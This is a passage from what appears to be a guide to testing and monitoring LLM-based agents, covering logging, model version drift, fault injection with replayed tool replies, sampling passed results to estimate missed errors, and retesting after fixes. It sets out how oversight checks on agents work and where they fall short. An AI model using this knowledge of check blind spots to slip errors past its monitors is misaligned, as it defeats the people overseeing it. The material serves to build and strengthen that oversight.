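- The outcome of each check, with "not run" as a separate value from "passed"
- What the harness did, and what the agent did next, including any repeated action
- The final answer, and any later verdict by a person
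- The versions of the model, the prompt, the tool description and the checks

The model's version may be hard to establish. *CatchBench* (2026), a study of when agent failures can be caught, points out that the model name an API returns doesn't identify the exact version that answered. A provider could therefore change the model without any change appearing in the log.

Test runs should use the same log format as ordinary ones. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected fault on the normal record of the call it affected, so a developer can compare clean and faulty runs step by step.

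Reviewing flagged results can show how often the flags are mistaken, but not what errors the checks miss. To find those, a person has to examine a random sample of results that passed. The sample needs to be fairly large. If 2% of results are wrong and the checks catch 80% of those errors, only about four in every thousand passed results will be wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about one error.

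The developer should repeat the full test after changing the model, the prompt, a tool, the framework or a check. A new model alone can change the results considerably, as shown when the three frontier models responded differently to the same warnings. APIs and hosted models can also change without notice, so the developer should run a small, fixed set of clean and faulty tasks on a schedule. A sudden rise or fall in the number of flags is another reason to test again.

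After a fix, the developer should first retest the exact fault that caused the problem. Mazumder and Lia's tool records the replies from a clean run and replays them with one changed, then applies the same change again after the fix. But once the agent takes a different path, its later calls go to the real tools, so this test should also run in a test copy. The developer then needs to repeat the clean tasks and the other faults, because a fix for one fault may cause false alarms or block a correct answer elsewhere.

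Every wrong result that gets past the checks in ordinary use should become a new test case. At first, the case is a good example of a fault the developer didn't expect. Once the developer has written a check for it, the case only shows whether that check still works, and the developer needs new faults to find out what the checks still miss.
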